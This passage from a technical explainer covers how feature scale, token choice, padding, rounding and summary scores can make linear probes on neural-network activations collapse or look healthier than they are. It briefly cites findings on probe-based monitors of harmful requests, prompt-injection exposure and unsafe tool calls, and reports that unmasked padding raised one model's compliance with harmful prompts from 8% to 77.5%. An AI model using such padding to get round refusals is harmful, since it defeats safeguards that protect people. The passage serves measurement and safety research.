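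A dimension with a value near 1,000 would lower the learning-rate limit in the worked example to about 0.00003, and feature B would need about 500,000 steps. But the effect on a real probe depends on which tokens it reads:

- If the probe averages over all tokens, a value of 1,000 on the first token adds 50 to the average for a text of 20 tokens and 10 for a text of 100. The largest feature then mostly tracks the length of the text.
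- If the probe reads the last token, the massive value may appear for texts that end in a full stop and be missing for the rest. The feature then has an enormous variance that reflects punctuation.

Storing activations in the 16-bit format float16 adds another risk, because it cannot hold values above about 65,500. Activations in Gemma-3 exceed that limit and become infinite. Subtracting an infinite mean from an infinite value gives NaN, the code for an undefined number, and a single NaN feature makes the whole logit NaN. Checking whether NaN is greater than a threshold always returns false, so a hand-written probe can label every affected item negative without raising an error. Smaller values stay finite but lose precision. Near 1,000, neighbouring float16 numbers are half a unit apart, so rounding removes any finer variation in that dimension.

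### Evidence from vision models

The clearest experiments on scaling come from computer vision, where researchers use linear probes to compare networks trained on unlabelled images. In *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained probes on six such networks and a supervised one, DeiT, to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used the probe settings published with three of the networks, DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE. The learning rates were 0.001, 3 and 0.1 respectively, and the batch sizes and other details also differed.

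Only the MAE setting included batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Lee and colleagues then added it to the other two settings and switched off its trainable scale and shift, so it only standardised the features. The table gives the percentage of validation images the probes classified correctly for four of the networks.

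| Network | DINO setting | MoCo v3 setting | MAE setting | DINO setting, normalised | MoCo v3 setting, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| DINO | 76.9 | 70.5 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 |

Without normalisation, which network looked better could depend on the setting. DINO scored 29 points higher than MoCo v3 under DINO's own setting, but almost 3 points lower under MoCo v3's. With normalisation, DINO scored about 3 points higher under both, and the differences between settings shrank to around one point.

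The three settings differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of scale. Adding normalisation to a fixed setting isolates it much better, and this more than doubled MAE's score under the DINO setting. The probes lost accuracy, but nothing suggests that any of them collapsed completely. A probe that gave every image the same label would have scored 0.1%, far below MAE's 32.3%.

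Lee and colleagues blame differences in variance more than differences in mean, because a probe can correct a shifted mean by changing its intercept. The best possible probe makes this correction, but gradient descent can take a long time to reach it, as the worked example shows.

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott et al., 2024) tested 26 networks with and without batch normalisation before the classifier. Normalisation greatly improved probes on networks with unscaled features, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, and made no difference for DINO. The paper also tested normalisation when training the whole network, which researchers usually assume will correct the scale. For MaskFeat, it helped a lot when training was short and only a little when training was long. This fits the explanation that poor scaling mainly slows learning.

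### Fixed training recipes

Johny and Sankoorikal found that a fixed training recipe left one probe close to chance. They were re-examining a claim that brief extra training on unlabelled EEG recordings makes a network's frozen features much better for detecting seizures. On one dataset, they trained a linear probe on the original features of a network called BIOT, using AdamW (a variant of Adam), a learning rate of 0.0004 and ten passes through the data. The probe's AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.513, where guessing gives 0.5. When they tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on the same features, with up to 500 passes, the AUROC rose to 0.736.

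The signal was already there without the extra training, but the probe trained with the fixed recipe failed to use it, which exaggerated the benefit of the extra training. With the fixed recipe, the extra training seemed to improve the AUROC by 9.2 points (hundredths), but the difference was 1.7 points when the probes were equally tuned. Standardising the features removed most of the apparent benefit even under the fixed recipe, leaving all the average differences within two points of zero across two networks and three data settings.

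Feature scale can bias this kind of comparison because one learning rate suits some features better than others. BIOT's features were 3.5 to 11 times larger with random weights than with pretrained ones, which would let a probe with a fixed training recipe learn faster from the random features. Even the wider search may have been too narrow. Of the 1,010 selected fits, 864 were at the edge of the range of settings, and 428 used the highest learning rate available.

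*NeurDuo-EEG* raises the same concern about comparing several networks with one classifier. The spread of the networks' outputs differed by more than a factor of ten, so the same learning rate would have had a different effect for each network. Its remedy is layer normalisation, which it calls "not optional".

Theodoridis and colleagues standardised the activations in their study of traffic scenes for a similar reason. The variances differed substantially from layer to layer, which could make comparisons between layers unreliable. They also tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They say that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations, but they cite only four papers, all influential, including those by Alain and Bengio and by Nanda and colleagues.

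Poor scaling can also harm a probe that needs no optimiser. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* also tests a difference-of-means probe on raw activations. Its weight vector is the average positive activation minus the average negative one, so there is no learning rate to get wrong. But features with large values can still outweigh useful ones in the score. With 70 positives and 930 negatives, an irrelevant feature with a standard deviation of 100 would get a weight of about 12, positive or negative, by chance alone. It would then shift a typical score by about 1,200, while feature B would separate the classes by only 9.

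### Can rescaling matter if it leaves separability unchanged?

Standardisation replaces each feature xⱼ by (xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ, where μⱼ and σⱼ are its training mean and standard deviation. One might object that this cannot help a linear probe. As Theodoridis and colleagues point out, the change is affine (a shift and a rescaling), so it cannot alter whether the classes are linearly separable. Any probe on standardised features with weights w′ and intercept b′ has an exact equivalent on the raw ones:

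wⱼ = w′ⱼ/σⱼ and b = b′ − Σⱼ w′ⱼμⱼ/σⱼ

*HalluTracer* uses such a conversion to express its trained probes in terms of raw activations.

Standardising the features doesn't change which linear probes are possible, but it can change which one training finds. As the last section showed, a penalty or a short run limits how much the probe uses features with a small spread. The predictions are the same with raw and standardised features only if the probe trains without a penalty until it reaches a unique minimum.

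Many probes have no such minimum. If there are at least as many features as training examples, which is common with language models, some weighted sum will usually separate the training data perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* cites a proof that, in this case, steepest descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Rescaling a feature changes these distances, so even very long training gives different boundaries for raw and standardised features.

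Standardisation rescales each feature separately, so it doesn't fix poor conditioning caused by correlations between features. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.999 and the signal is in their difference, the curvature of the loss is still about 2,000 times smaller along that difference than along their sum.

Layer normalisation, as in *NeurDuo-EEG*, rescales the entries within one activation vector, whereas standardisation rescales each feature across many examples. Layer normalisation can therefore leave some features much larger than others. In a vector of 4,096 entries where one is 1,000 and the rest are around 1, it reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. Scaling within an example can still be useful. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), which probes the weights of networks rather than their activations, applied it to several groups of features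 and gained 2.8 points of accuracy on average.

### Hazards of standardisation

Dividing by a standard deviation close to zero can produce huge values. Suppose a feature equals 0.5 for every training example, apart from rounding errors of about 0.000001. If it is 0.51 in new data, its standardised value is about 10,000, and even a weight of 0.001 moves the logit by about 10. If all the new data share this shift, every item may get the same label. Removing such features before scaling avoids the problem.

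Batch normalisation adds a small number to the variance, 0.00001 by default in PyTorch, to avoid extreme values. As a result, it doesn't fully rescale very small features. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.0001 ends up with a standard deviation of about 0.03 instead of 1.

Standardisation also amplifies noise. Suppose one informative feature has a standard deviation of 1 and 999 irrelevant ones have standard deviations of 0.01. On the raw features, a moderate penalty leaves the irrelevant ones with almost no effect on the predictions. After standardisation, the penalty restricts them no more than it restricts the informative one, and 1,000 features are generally enough to fit any labels on 1,000 training examples perfectly. The probe may then do worse on new data than one trained on the raw features, unless the researcher strengthens the penalty.

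The means and standard deviations used for standardising must come from the training data. Computing them from the test data leaks information about the test set into the evaluation, and it can also stop a sound probe from working. For example, suppose a monitor built on feature B receives a batch of 70 harmful requests and nothing else. If the software standardises the batch by its own mean, the average harmful request gets the same standardised value as the average training example, and the probe gives it a probability of about 0.0016. The monitor would then catch about 3 of the 70 requests, compared with about 52 if it used the training statistics.

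Batch normalisation left in training mode scales activations using statistics from the current batch, instead of the averages stored during training that it uses in evaluation mode. Forgetting to switch modes is an easy mistake with other components too. Johny and Sankoorikal found that published code had left a frozen network in training mode, so dropout kept setting random parts of its activations to zero. They attribute a loss of 11.4 points of AUROC to this.

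A probe trained on standardised features needs the means and standard deviations used to standardise them. Suppose a feature with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 has a standardised weight of −0.05, too small to matter much. If someone applies the saved weights to raw activations, this feature alone lowers every logit by 5, and the probe may label everything negative; a weight of 0.05 would raise every logit by 5. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* therefore keeps each probe's own standardisation when testing it on activations computed with other number formats and batch sizes. *HalluTracer* converts the weights to raw units, so the probe doesn't need a separate scaler.

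## Where do near-constant features come from, and how can they be found before training?

Some near-constant features come from mistakes in extracting or saving the activations, and others from the network itself. A researcher can find most of them by computing a few statistics on the saved activations before training a probe.

### Reading the wrong token

A language model produces an activation vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which token's vector to give the probe. In a causal model, the usual design for generating text, each token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, write this rule as a mask that the model adds to its attention scores:

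Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ becomes an attention weight of zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself at every layer, so its vector carries no information about the rest of the prompt. Many models put the same beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) before every prompt. A probe on that position receives the same vector 1,000 times, so it can do no better than the intercept-only solution. If the model adds no such token, the vector depends only on the first token of the prompt.

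This mistake is easy to make because the first position is a sensible choice in encoders such as BERT, where every token can attend to the whole text. A causal mask prevents the first token from doing this. When Zhu and colleagues lifted the mask for the BOS token at a single layer, Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, which suggests that later tokens made some use of the information gathered at BOS.

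A summary token can also be a poor choice when it can attend to every other token. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, compared six audio encoders on 13 datasets and concluded that the summary token loses information about short, localised sounds. The token's vector varies from clip to clip, but a linear probe on it understates the encoder's quality.

Chat models wrap each prompt in a template of fixed tokens. Those before the user's text are constant for the same reason as BOS, but those after it can be very informative because they can attend to the text. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes on a separator token identified which task a model had been shown examples of with 62.5% accuracy at the lowest layer and 100% by layer 4. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also reads a template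 token, and notes that its position differs between models. Code that counts a fixed number of tokens from the start or end can therefore work for one model and pick a useless token in another.

Before the first attention layer, a token's vector depends only on the token itself and, in some models, its position. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* saves 29 vectors per question, all from the last token of the prompt, and the first comes from before any attention. If every prompt ends with the same token and the model has not yet added information about position, that first vector is the same for every question, so a probe on it should predict only the majority class, which is no cause for concern.

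Researchers should train and test a probe on the same token position, whichever they pick, because each position has its own class means and spread. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probe directions on last tokens and found that they did worse when every token was scored and the highest score was kept.

### Padding and truncation

To process several prompts at once, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. SemanticDiff's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* shows a change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose tokenizers pad on the right by default. In a batch 50 positions wide, a 20-token prompt fills positions 1 to 20, and positions 21 to 50 are padding. A researcher who takes the vector at the last position gets a padding vector for every prompt except the longest. This vector need not be constant,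 since the padding comes after the text and can attend to it, but training did not reward the model for putting useful information there.

The opposite mistake is more likely to give constant features. With padding on the left, the same prompt fills positions 31 to 50. If the code uses the prompt's length as an index, it reads position 20, which has only padding before it. Every prompt up to half as long as the batch is wide would then get nearly the same vector. (Some attention code treats positions with nothing to attend to in a special way, so the result can vary.)

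A missing attention mask causes a different problem, because the model treats padding as real input. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, imitated this error in ten models by placing up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before each prompt. Activations moved a lot in Llama-2-7B and little in the Gemma models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 8% of harmful prompts without padding and 77.5% with 128 padding tokens. The shift in activations depends on how many padding tokens a prompt gets, so this error adds variation instead of removing it. A probe might still work, because Himelstein and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of padding and how well harmful and harmless prompts separated.

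Truncation can make whole inputs identical. Suppose every prompt starts with 600 tokens of instructions and the tokenizer keeps only the first 512. The model then receives the same input for every example, so the features are identical whichever token or layer the probe uses. If the instructions take 480 tokens instead, the model receives only the first 32 tokens of each text, and the probe can succeed only if those tokens contain evidence of the label.

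### Rounding

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but only eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart. If a feature has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 988 of 1,000 values become exactly 100, and the rest become 99.5 or 100.5. In float16, the spacing is 0.0625, so the same feature would still take about ten distinct values.

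How much signal survives rounding depends partly on where the class means fall relative to the rounding boundaries. Suppose the class means for this feature differ by 0.3, or three standard deviations, so that without rounding the best probe would again find about 52 of the 70 test positives. If the mean is 100 for negatives and 100.3 for positives, the rounding boundary at 100.25 lies between them, and a probe on the rounded values still finds about 48. If the means are 99.85 and 100.15, both are below that boundary, and the probe finds only about 11.

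Converting the saved values to 32 bits doesn't restore the lost digits, and saving them in 32 bits doesn't help if the model ran in bfloat16. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers now loads a model in the number format given in its configuration file unless the user chooses another. NewReleases, a site that copies software release notes, lists this default among the library's breaking changes. An old script that doesn't set a number format may therefore produce coarser activations than before.

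A network can also map different inputs to vectors so close together that its number format can't represent the difference. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a sequence with a copy whose last token was repeated. They proved that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the effect of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

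*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this result covers only a repeated last token, and proves a more general one. The problem could affect a probe that has to detect one extra entry in a long, repetitive log, but it seems much less likely with ordinary sentences.

### Networks that give similar vectors to different inputs

Activation vectors in language models often point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath. They reported in 2018 that word vectors share a large mean and a few dominant directions, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. Ethayarajh extended the finding to BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel described "rogue dimensions" that obscure the quality of a representation.

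Newer models are anisotropic too, though to very different degrees. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosine similarities between random pairs of 0.86 to 0.99 in 21 models, each measured at one selected layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

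Anisotropy is normal in a working model, but an encoder can also collapse during self-supervised training, which uses no labels. A common method trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image. An encoder that gives every image the same vector meets this goal perfectly, so the method needs something extra to keep the vectors of different images apart.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *IConE*, show that this safeguard often depends on large training batches. They trained encoders on small sets of medical images and classified new images by their nearest neighbours. On six sets of 3D scans, using 20 neighbours, the VICReg method reached a balanced accuracy (the share of each class labelled correctly, averaged over classes) of 57.0% with batches of 64 images and 45.2% with batches of 4. Their own method, which keeps a separate reference vector for every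 training image, reached 58.8% and 60.6% respectively.

Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, describe a collapse that is harder to notice. They split about 58,000 scientific papers into parts, such as claims, methods and results, and trained a network to predict the vector of a hidden part from the paper's other parts. It predicted "essentially one vector" for 4,000 different papers. The network also produces the target vectors, so these could become easy to predict if it encoded the kind of part and not the paper it came from. In the trained vectors, the kind of part accounted for 99.61% of the variance and the paper for 0.39%. In the text features that the network started from, the kind of part accounted for 0.40% and the paper for 86.05%.

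Rabby and Auer then repaired the training method and tested it with two losses. With a contrastive loss, which rewards telling papers apart, a probe for a reasoning task scored 0.862. With a regression loss and everything else unchanged, the probe scored 0.567, the same as always predicting the majority class. The regression loss had reached 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵, so judged by the loss alone, training had succeeded. These results come from a single collection of papers.

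### Checks on the saved activations

Let X be the table of training activations, with a row for each of N examples and a column for each feature. It is best to convert the values to 64-bit floating point before computing anything. In 32 bits, computing the variance as the mean square minus the squared mean can fail completely for a feature with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both terms are near one million, where 32-bit numbers are 0.06 apart, and the variance is only 0.01.

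One line of code can count the distinct rows of the feature matrix X. If 1,000 examples give only one distinct row, this suggests that the features came from the first token or a fixed template token, or that truncation removed the text that differed. If 400 short prompts all returned the same padding vector and the other 600 vectors were distinct, the count would be 601. Copies can be counted as distinct if they differ slightly in rounding, for example because the software processed them in batches of different sizes. Repeating the count after rounding the values helps catch these.

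Duplicates can also come from the data, and they don't always hurt the probe's score. In Rabby and Auer's collection, 25.96% of the passages meant to contradict a claim were exact copies of other passages, including one string that appeared 3,031 times. Passages meant to support a claim had almost no duplicates. A probe could score well on this data by recognising filler text, so duplicates should be counted separately for each class.

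**Standard deviation of each feature.** The standard deviation σⱼ is useful on its own and in two ratios:

σⱼ / |μⱼ| and σⱼ / Δⱼ

Here μⱼ is the feature's mean and Δⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring representable numbers near that mean. For a mean between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, the spacing is 2ᵏ⁻⁷ in bfloat16, 2ᵏ⁻¹⁰ in float16 and 2ᵏ⁻²³ in float32. A small σⱼ means a penalty or a short training run may keep the probe from using the feature. A small σⱼ/|μⱼ means the offset will slow gradient descent, for the reason given in the last section. If σⱼ/Δⱼ is below about 1, rounding has probably destroyed much of the variation. For the feature with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1, σⱼ/Δⱼ is 0.2 in bfloat16, 1.6 in float16 and about 13,000 in float32. Δⱼ should be the spacing in the coarsest format used anywhere in the calculation, which may not be the format of the saved file.

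**Mean pairwise cosine.** *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) averages the cosine similarity over 10,000 random pairs. It also divides the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors. Both measures are near 1 when all the vectors share a dominant direction. If r is the typical distance of a vector from the mean, divided by the length of the mean, the average cosine is roughly

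1 / (1 + r²)

An average of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a spread of about 10% of the mean's length, and the 0.9999 that Wagh and Singh measured in Mamba corresponds to about 1%.

The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the vectors, so it can be a poor guide to whether a probe will train. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average vector for each token type in GPT-2. The mean of these vectors had a length of 35 at the first layer and 379 at the last. The vectors' typical distance from it was about 0.8 times that length in the early layers and 0.3 times at the end. By the formula, the cosine rises from about 0.6 to 0.9, which suggests less variation. But the distance grows from about 28 to 114, so a penalty on the probe's weights would interfere less at the last layer than at the first.

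Subtracting the mean vector removes the shared direction, and the average cosine then falls to about zero for almost any data. The average *squared* cosine is more useful after centring. It is near 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and about 0.01 if it spreads evenly over 100 directions. If the vectors are identical, centring leaves only zeros and the cosine is undefined.

**Effective rank.** This estimates how many directions the vectors use. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) gives the formula in terms of the singular values s₁, s₂, … of the table, which measure how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions:

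effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 98, 1 and 1 give 1.1. Effective rank depends heavily on whether the researcher centres the data first. The table below compares three sets of 1,000 vectors with 100 independent features, stored in float32. Every feature has a mean of 10, and only the standard deviation (SD) differs between sets.

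| Check | SD 0.000001 (rounding noise) | SD 0.1 | SD 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct vectors | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SD divided by number spacing | about 1 | about 100,000 | about 10 million |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| Effective rank before centring | 1.0 | 2.0 | about 87 |
| Effective rank after centring | about 99 | about 99 | about 99 |

After centring, 1,000 copies of one vector with a little rounding noise look as rich as data that really vary. Before centring, the middle set looks almost as poor as the copies, although its variation is far above the rounding error. Only comparing the variation with the spacing between representable numbers clearly separates the middle set from the copies.

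Researchers also disagree about whether a high effective rank is good. Almpanakis and Kreshuk found that encoders with a higher effective rank tended to have more accurate linear probes, but *Latent Thinking Optimization* treats a higher effective rank as a sign of noise.

**Difference between class means.** None of the checks so far uses the labels except the duplicate count by class. For one feature, the obvious measure is

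dⱼ = (μⱼ⁺ − μⱼ⁻) / σⱼ,within

where μⱼ⁺ and μⱼ⁻ are the means of the positive and negative examples, and σⱼ,within is the standard deviation within a class. Feature B and the tiny feature from the earlier examples both have d = 3, although their raw gaps are 3 and 0.03. A large d together with a small raw gap therefore points to a signal that a badly trained probe could miss.

With 70 positives and 930 negatives, a feature unrelated to the label gets a d of about 0.12 in either direction by chance. Among 4,096 such independent features, the largest d would be around 0.47, so a single feature at that level is not evidence of a signal.

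Many small gaps can add up to a strong signal that no single dⱼ reveals. The version for all features together is

D² = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ_W is the matrix of variances and covariances within classes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* derives its probe direction from the same two ingredients, so computing D is already close to fitting a probe. It can overfit like one too. With more features than examples, Σ_W has no inverse, and the researcher has to stabilise it and test the resulting direction on held-out data.

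### How much the checks can prove

Low-variance directions can still carry information. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* examined layers where the representations of different languages seemed to merge. A projection onto the directions of largest variance, which kept only two directions in many of the models, had lost the language of the text. Probes showed that the discarded directions still encoded it.

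Rabby and Auer found something similar when they changed how their network combined the vectors of a paper's parts. The effective rank fell from about 18 to 1.25, yet the score of a probe for the paper's research field rose from 0.871 to 0.963. Even when one direction has by far the largest singular value, the other directions can still contain the information needed to predict the label.

High variance doesn't prove that features are informative, either. The same network's vectors for individual parts had an effective rank of 18 to 47, depending on the kind of part, but its predictions were no better than chance at finding the hidden part among all the papers. Almost all the variation was between kinds of part. A dataset that mixes two prompt templates can hide a failure in the same way. If the probe reads a token that comes before the user's text, the vectors differ between templates but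 are identical within each one, so the overall standard deviation looks normal. Running the checks separately for each template, data source or category would expose this.

The probe's own preprocessing can also remove a low-variance signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* standardises 2,048 features and then keeps the 16 directions of largest variance. Even after standardisation, a group of 100 strongly correlated features forms a direction with a variance near 100. A useful feature that is uncorrelated with the others has a variance of 1 and will probably not make the top 16. The paper repeats its analysis with 4 to 64 directions to check that the results don't depend on the choice of 16, but a signal outside the top 64 would be missing from every run. A probe that fails after such a step should therefore also be trained on the full set of features.

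## Why can accuracy and other summary scores look healthy after a collapse?

If 93% of the test items are negative, a probe that labels every item negative is right 93% of the time. Any score that counts all items equally, such as accuracy, will therefore be high, whatever the probe has learned. Other scores give the rare class more weight or depend only on how the probe ranks the items, so the same probe can get very different scores.

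### Common scores and their values

Most scores use only the four counts in the confusion matrix: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). For N test items:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- F1 for the positive class = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For the negative class, TN replaces TP. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, and weighted F1 weights each by its class's share of the test items.
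- Balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

The other two scores use the probe's output before any threshold. Log loss is the cross-entropy loss on the test items, and AUROC compares the score s⁺ of a random positive with the score s⁻ of a random negative:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The second term, which counts ties as one half, matters for a collapsed probe. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) omits it from its definition, which taken literally would give a constant probe an AUROC of 0. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) includes it, which gives 0.5.

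The table compares three probes on the 1,000 test items. The first gives every item a probability of 0.07. The second, from the worked example on near-constant features, has a tiny weight because of scikit-learn's default penalty. It ranks the items well, but none of its probabilities is near 0.5. The third is the best linear probe on the same feature. It finds 52 of the 70 positives, with 8 false positives.

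| Score | Constant output | Good ranking, nothing above 0.5 | Working probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.974 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.973 |
| Macro F1 | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.893 |
| F1, positive class | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.867 |
| Log loss | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.073 |
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 look healthy in all three columns because the prevalence of the majority class inflates them. If q is the majority class's share of the data, a collapsed probe has an accuracy of q and a weighted F1 of 2q²/(1 + q). With 1% positives, these are 0.990 and 0.985.

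Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any collapsed two-class probe, which makes the failure easy to spot. Macro F1 also reveals a collapse, but the score depends on the class balance. It equals q/(1 + q), where q is the majority class's share of the data, and ranges from 0.33 for equal classes to almost 0.5 for very unequal ones. A macro F1 of 0.45 is therefore better than a collapsed probe would score on balanced data, but worse than one would score here.

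F1 for a single class depends on which class the researcher calls positive. Wagh and Singh's probe labelled all 1,043 sentences acceptable, and 721 of them were. Its F1 is 0.82 if "acceptable" is the positive class and 0 if "unacceptable" is.

The constant probe's log loss equals the label entropy. The working probe's log loss is 71% lower than that, and the second probe's is only 1.5% lower. Log loss is the only score in the table that distinguishes all three probes, though the small gap between the constant probe and the second probe is easy to overlook.

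AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it cannot show that the second probe labels everything negative. But if a researcher passes predicted labels to the AUROC function instead of scores, the result for this probe will be 0.5, because the AUROC of binary predictions equals their balanced accuracy.

### When a useful probe scores below the baseline

Accuracy can also hide how useful a probe is. With a threshold of 0.07 instead of 0.5, the working probe would find about 65 of the 70 positives and raise about 62 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would rise to about 0.93, but its accuracy would be 0.933, hardly better than a collapsed probe's.

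Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *PRISM*. They trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a harmful request with an unsafe tool call, such as one that filters job candidates by neighbourhood income. The table gives the results at the layer they selected for each model.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Other labelled responses | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of majority baseline (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
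|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2,558 | 93.83 | 99.92 | 96.91 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 318 | 2,241 | 83.21 | 87.57 | 85.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,715 | 826 | 73.39 | 67.49 | 73.66 |

For Qwen, the probe's accuracy is six points lower than always answering "safe" would give, yet its balanced accuracy is close to perfect. The percentages fit only one confusion matrix, in which the probe caught both unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 158 safe ones. Macro F1 would have been higher for a collapsed probe (0.4998) than for this one (0.496).

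Many of the false alarms were unavoidable. The probe reads the activations before the model responds, so it must give the same label to all 32 responses sampled for a prompt, and its 160 alarms came from 5 of the 80 prompts. Even if both unsafe responses came from one prompt, flagging only that prompt would produce 30 false alarms. Any alarm would therefore lower accuracy, so no probe of this design could beat the baseline.

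The 96.91% balanced accuracy is still weak evidence that the Qwen probe works, because half of the score depends on two responses. Missing one of them would have lowered it to 71.9%. Both responses came from the same family of scenarios, so they are not independent successes.

Bonás and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 11 scenario families 10,000 times. Each resample had a (10/11)¹¹, or about 35%, chance of omitting the family with the unsafe responses. Balanced accuracy was undefined in the 3,491 resamples that contained only one class, because the share of unsafe responses caught was 0/0. They excluded these resamples, so all the others contained the two successes. They warn that even a narrow interval would be weak evidence about the layer's reliability.

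The Ministral result is much more robust. The probe detected about 280 of the 318 unsafe responses, with about 390 false alarms. Its predictions are clearly informative, even though its accuracy is four percentage points below the baseline.

### How comparisons hide a collapse

Researchers often train a probe on every layer and plot accuracy against depth. If every probe has collapsed, the plot is a flat line at 0.930, and a reader could conclude that the property is equally easy to decode at every layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* guards against this by drawing the majority baseline for each of its five probe targets. When separating refusals from wrong answers, always predicting "wrong" would give 73.2% accuracy. For that probe, the paper also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944 at the best layer.

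Balanced accuracy has the same baseline, 0.5, for every two-class target. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), it rises from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20, then levels off between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36. A collapse cannot explain this plateau because it is well above 0.5.

Selecting the layer with the highest accuracy can favour a collapsed probe. On the Qwen data, a layer whose probe never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 99.92%, higher than any layer whose probe did. Bonás and colleagues avoided this by selecting on balanced accuracy.

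*Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) selects its layer by micro F1, which is computed from the combined counts for all labels. Its probe identifies the sources named in a query, and some sources are far more common than others. Suppose one source appears in 900 queries and the probe always finds it, while another appears in 30 and the probe never does. With no false positives, micro F1 is 0.984 and macro F1 is 0.5. The paper's class-balanced training loss makes such a failure less likely, but a failure like this would lower micro F1 only slightly.

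Choosing the best of many layers on the test data inflates any score. *Why2Speak* therefore chooses each layer using the training data alone.

Differences in prevalence between data splits can look like changes in the probe. A collapsed probe with an accuracy of 0.93 on this test set would score 0.98 on a split with 2% positives, which might be mistaken for good generalisation. On a balanced split, its accuracy would be 0.50 and its log loss would rise from 0.254 to 1.37. Tyagi and Heimersheim test all their probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, so a collapse would be visible even in plain accuracy.

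Averages over tasks can hide a collapse on some of them. The five targets in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* have majority baselines between 53% and 73%, so probes that had collapsed on all five would average about 65% accuracy, which looks better than chance to anyone who assumes that guessing gives 50%.

Averaging over items has a similar effect. *RadSight* (2026) describes a radiology model that was right on 96.45% of negative cases but only 30.38% of positive ones, and never predicted four of the diseases. At a prevalence of 7%, those two rates would give an overall accuracy of 92%.

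### AUROC or balanced accuracy as the main score?

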